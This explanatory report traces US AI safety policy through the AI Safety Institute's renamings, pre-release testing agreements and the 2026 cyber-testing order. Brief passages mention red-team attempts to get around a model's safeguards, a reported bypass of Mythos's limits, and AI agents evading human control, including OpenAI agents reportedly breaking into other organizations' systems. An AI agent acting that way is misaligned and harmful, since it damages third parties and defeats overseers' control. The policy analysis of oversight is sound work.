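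Michael Kratsios, who now has Prabhakar's old job, argues that a patchwork of state laws harms innovation. CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* introduces him as a key force behind the plan, so his view carries weight inside the administration. The problem he describes is real, especially for a small company that would have to follow many sets of rules, and Buchanan had heard the same complaint from companies. This is a reason to have one national standard, but it doesn't show that the country would be better off with no standard while Congress fails to agree on one, which was the gap Prabhakar complained about.

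Prabhakar overstated her case when she said the Trump administration opposed every federal action. Trump had signed the Take It Down Act six months earlier, and in 2026 he issued an order on testing models before release. Her criticism is stronger when applied to general legislation. When she spoke, Congress had several proposals for overseeing AI but had passed no comprehensive law.

Trump signed the final order on state laws in December 2025. In it, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband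 money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but spare those protecting children, which partly answers Prabhakar's point. Preemption on that scale needs an act of Congress, and without one, a state's AI law stays in force unless a court strikes it down or the state gives way to keep its funding.

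## What happened to the US AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute outlasted Executive Order 14110 partly because the Commerce Department, rather than the order, had created it inside NIST in November 2023. When Trump revoked the order, the institute lost its instructions from the president but could keep its staff, budget and agreements with companies. But no statute required it to exist, so the Commerce Secretary could close it, rename it or give it different work.

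### Testing under Biden

The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House's National Economic Council and had been one of the main people behind Biden's order. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public conversation on July 31, Kelly described the institute's work as testing new models before release, writing guidance for developers, and doing research. Governments usually give these jobs to different bodies, but Kelly wanted them together because so much was still unknown, including why models produce some of their outputs and which safeguards work best. She thought NIST's long record of basic research made it a good place for them.

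The institute's head of safety was Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. The institute could also consult a consortium of 280 companies, universities and other organizations. Five days before the CSIS event, it published draft guidance on preventing deliberate misuse of advanced models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. The guidance covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and fabricated images of events.

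Kelly said that all the leading developers had committed to work with the institute on tests. Formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic followed in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a partly machine-written wiki and so a weak source on details. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release.

Companies gave the institute's staff access to models before the public could use them. The staff tested each model on tasks chosen to reveal dangerous abilities, with help from defense and intelligence agencies on hacking and from the health, energy and homeland security departments on biology. In their first joint test, the institute and its British government counterpart examined the abilities of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get around its safeguards. The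 company then heard the findings and decided what to do about them.

The institute could not set a minimum standard, require companies to fix problems, or delay a release. Kelly presented this as an advantage because a body that is not a regulator can change its methods quickly. Kelly also argued that companies had their own reason to cooperate, since an accident would put customers off, though that reason is probably weakest when a competitor is about to release first.

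Under the order's reporting duty, government staff relied on the companies' own test results. The agreements let them run tests themselves. After January 2025, only the agreements, which were voluntary, remained.

### Two new names and one new mission

Kelly left in February 2025. That June, Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He explained the change by saying that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint is odd because the institute's guidance was voluntary.

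But the mission did change. NIST's home page for the body under its latest name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also checks foreign systems for hidden backdoors and foreign influence. Kelly had wanted to work with allies on a coordinated response to AI risks. The center now has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help secure American dominance of international standards.

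The institute therefore kept testing for the most serious kinds of misuse, but lost the broader aim of making AI safe and the word "safety" in its name. Fabricated images are not among the risks named in its new mission.

In the fall of 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This second renaming seems to have had little to do with testing. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), was last edited on September 30, 2026, which suggests that the new wording dates from about then. CAISSI's mission statement is nearly the same as the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

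The voluntary agreements also continued. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wrote in June that CAISI had agreements with major developers to test models before release, and traced the process to the Biden administration. CAISI also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026, and agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, evaluate models during purchasing, according to NIST. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments by March 31, 2026 on draft guidance for testing language models. Prabhakar had wanted the institute to do this kind of measurement work.

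She had also said that the institute would need far more money, which it did not get. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. EA Crux Project gives the same figure for the institute's initial budget.

### Trump's 2026 order on testing

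On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for the government to examine some models before their developers release them widely. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) names Anthropic's Mythos model as one reason for the order. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April but restricted access because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A bank or hospital could use such a model to repair its systems, but a criminal could use it to shut them down. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order is meant to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and maintain American leadership in AI.

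Trump had been due to sign the executive order in May. Earlier drafts included a request for 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Brennan Center says Trump rejected the 90-day version because it might stifle innovation, and cites press reports that the investor David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March, was instrumental in the delay. Sacks dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

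The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the process, which has four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and a threshold.
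2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building is above the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, and a model above it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

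The 30 days come before the model goes to the other trusted partners, so a public release could be later. A company can also offer fewer days, because the period is "up to" 30. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

The order differs from Biden's reporting duty in most respects.

| | Reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Testing process in Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
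|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | No |
| Which models? | Those above a published amount of training computation, until Commerce set its own definition | Those above a classified level of hacking ability |
| Which risks? | Biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What does the government get? | Training plans, security measures and the company's own test results | Use of the model itself |
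| When? | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
| Who is in charge? | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Can officials block a release? | No | No |

Trump's order has two advantages over Biden's. It measures what a model can do instead of how much computation went into it, which avoids the main weakness of Biden's threshold. It also lets officials use a model themselves, so they don't have to rely on the developer's account of it. But companies can decline to show the government their models, and the order doesn't cover a model that is safe on cyberattacks but could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI's own agreements are the main way to test for biological risks.

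The order does not mention CAISI, and it lists the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, as only one of the parties to consult. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the new assessments might build on CAISI's tests, which would make sense given CAISI's experience. But the NSA makes the decisions, and the tests that count are classified, while CAISI's job was to lead unclassified ones.

A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that the NSA helps set the threshold and also decides which models are above it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Developers cannot see the tests or check that the NSA treats their competitors the same way, so they have less reason to volunteer. The order also does not define a trusted partner, so officials could give a commercial advantage to companies they already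 know. The memo proposes that federally funded research centers run the tests, that the NSA keep the final decision, and that NIST publish criteria for partners. It estimates that the testing would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year. Even the lower figure is three times CAISI's annual budget, and the money would pay only for tests of hacking ability.

The order also does not say what happens if officials are still worried on day 30. In principle, the developer can go ahead. The Brennan Center doubts that the choice is entirely free, because companies know that the administration can retaliate. In February, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label unconstitutional.

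Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export control bureau told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently after another company warned of a way around the models' limits on finding software flaws. The bureau did not need the new process to do this, because export law gives it some power over who may use a model. The testing center, a different part of the department, still has no such power.

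### Who runs the center now

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The Associated Press reports that the first started in April and was fired by the administration within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public reason for the resignation. The head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director since then.

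In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. By then OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. Developers benefit from a competent government tester, especially if the alternative is a stricter regulator, but the request at least shows that one major company did not see the center as a burden.

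In October the White House moved to take a more direct role in AI policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump announced the force on October 4, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became the administration's AI czar, responsible for coordinating federal work on AI. Neither move changed the center's legal position inside the Commerce Department.

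Eight days later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department meant the center's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center, which would make the move less of a takeover.

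On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, reported that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The Information's sources were current officials in two different departments, so the two accounts probably have separate origins. They agree on the direction of the change but differ on how formal it is, and neither establishes that the three officials have moved.

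Critics told the Associated Press that politics could now influence findings on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that officials might soften a result to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from science advisers.

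The official explanation is believable, because an order that divides testing among the Treasury, the NSA and CISA needs someone to coordinate it. The center has always belonged to a department whose secretary serves at the president's pleasure, and its first director came straight from the White House, so it was never independent in the way a court is. The reporting line matters more now because the center has stopped publishing its results. Outside researchers can no longer compare its findings with their own and notice if an unwelcome one is missing, so the public has to trust the people who receive the findings.

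However, the Associated Press's statement that the center has stopped publishing its research is too broad. On October 16, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents do something nobody told them to do. They include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, shutting it down, strengthening containment before letting an agent resume, and notifying the government. The guidance addresses AI agents evading human control, which Trump's testing order had left out. It followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems.

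The center issued more guidance after the Associated Press report. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on November 24, it asked for comments by February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. Uplift is central to judging whether a model would help an amateur make a weapon.

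CAISSI has stopped publishing results for particular models. In late November, the latest assessment featured on its home page was of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. That assessment still carried the center's old name.
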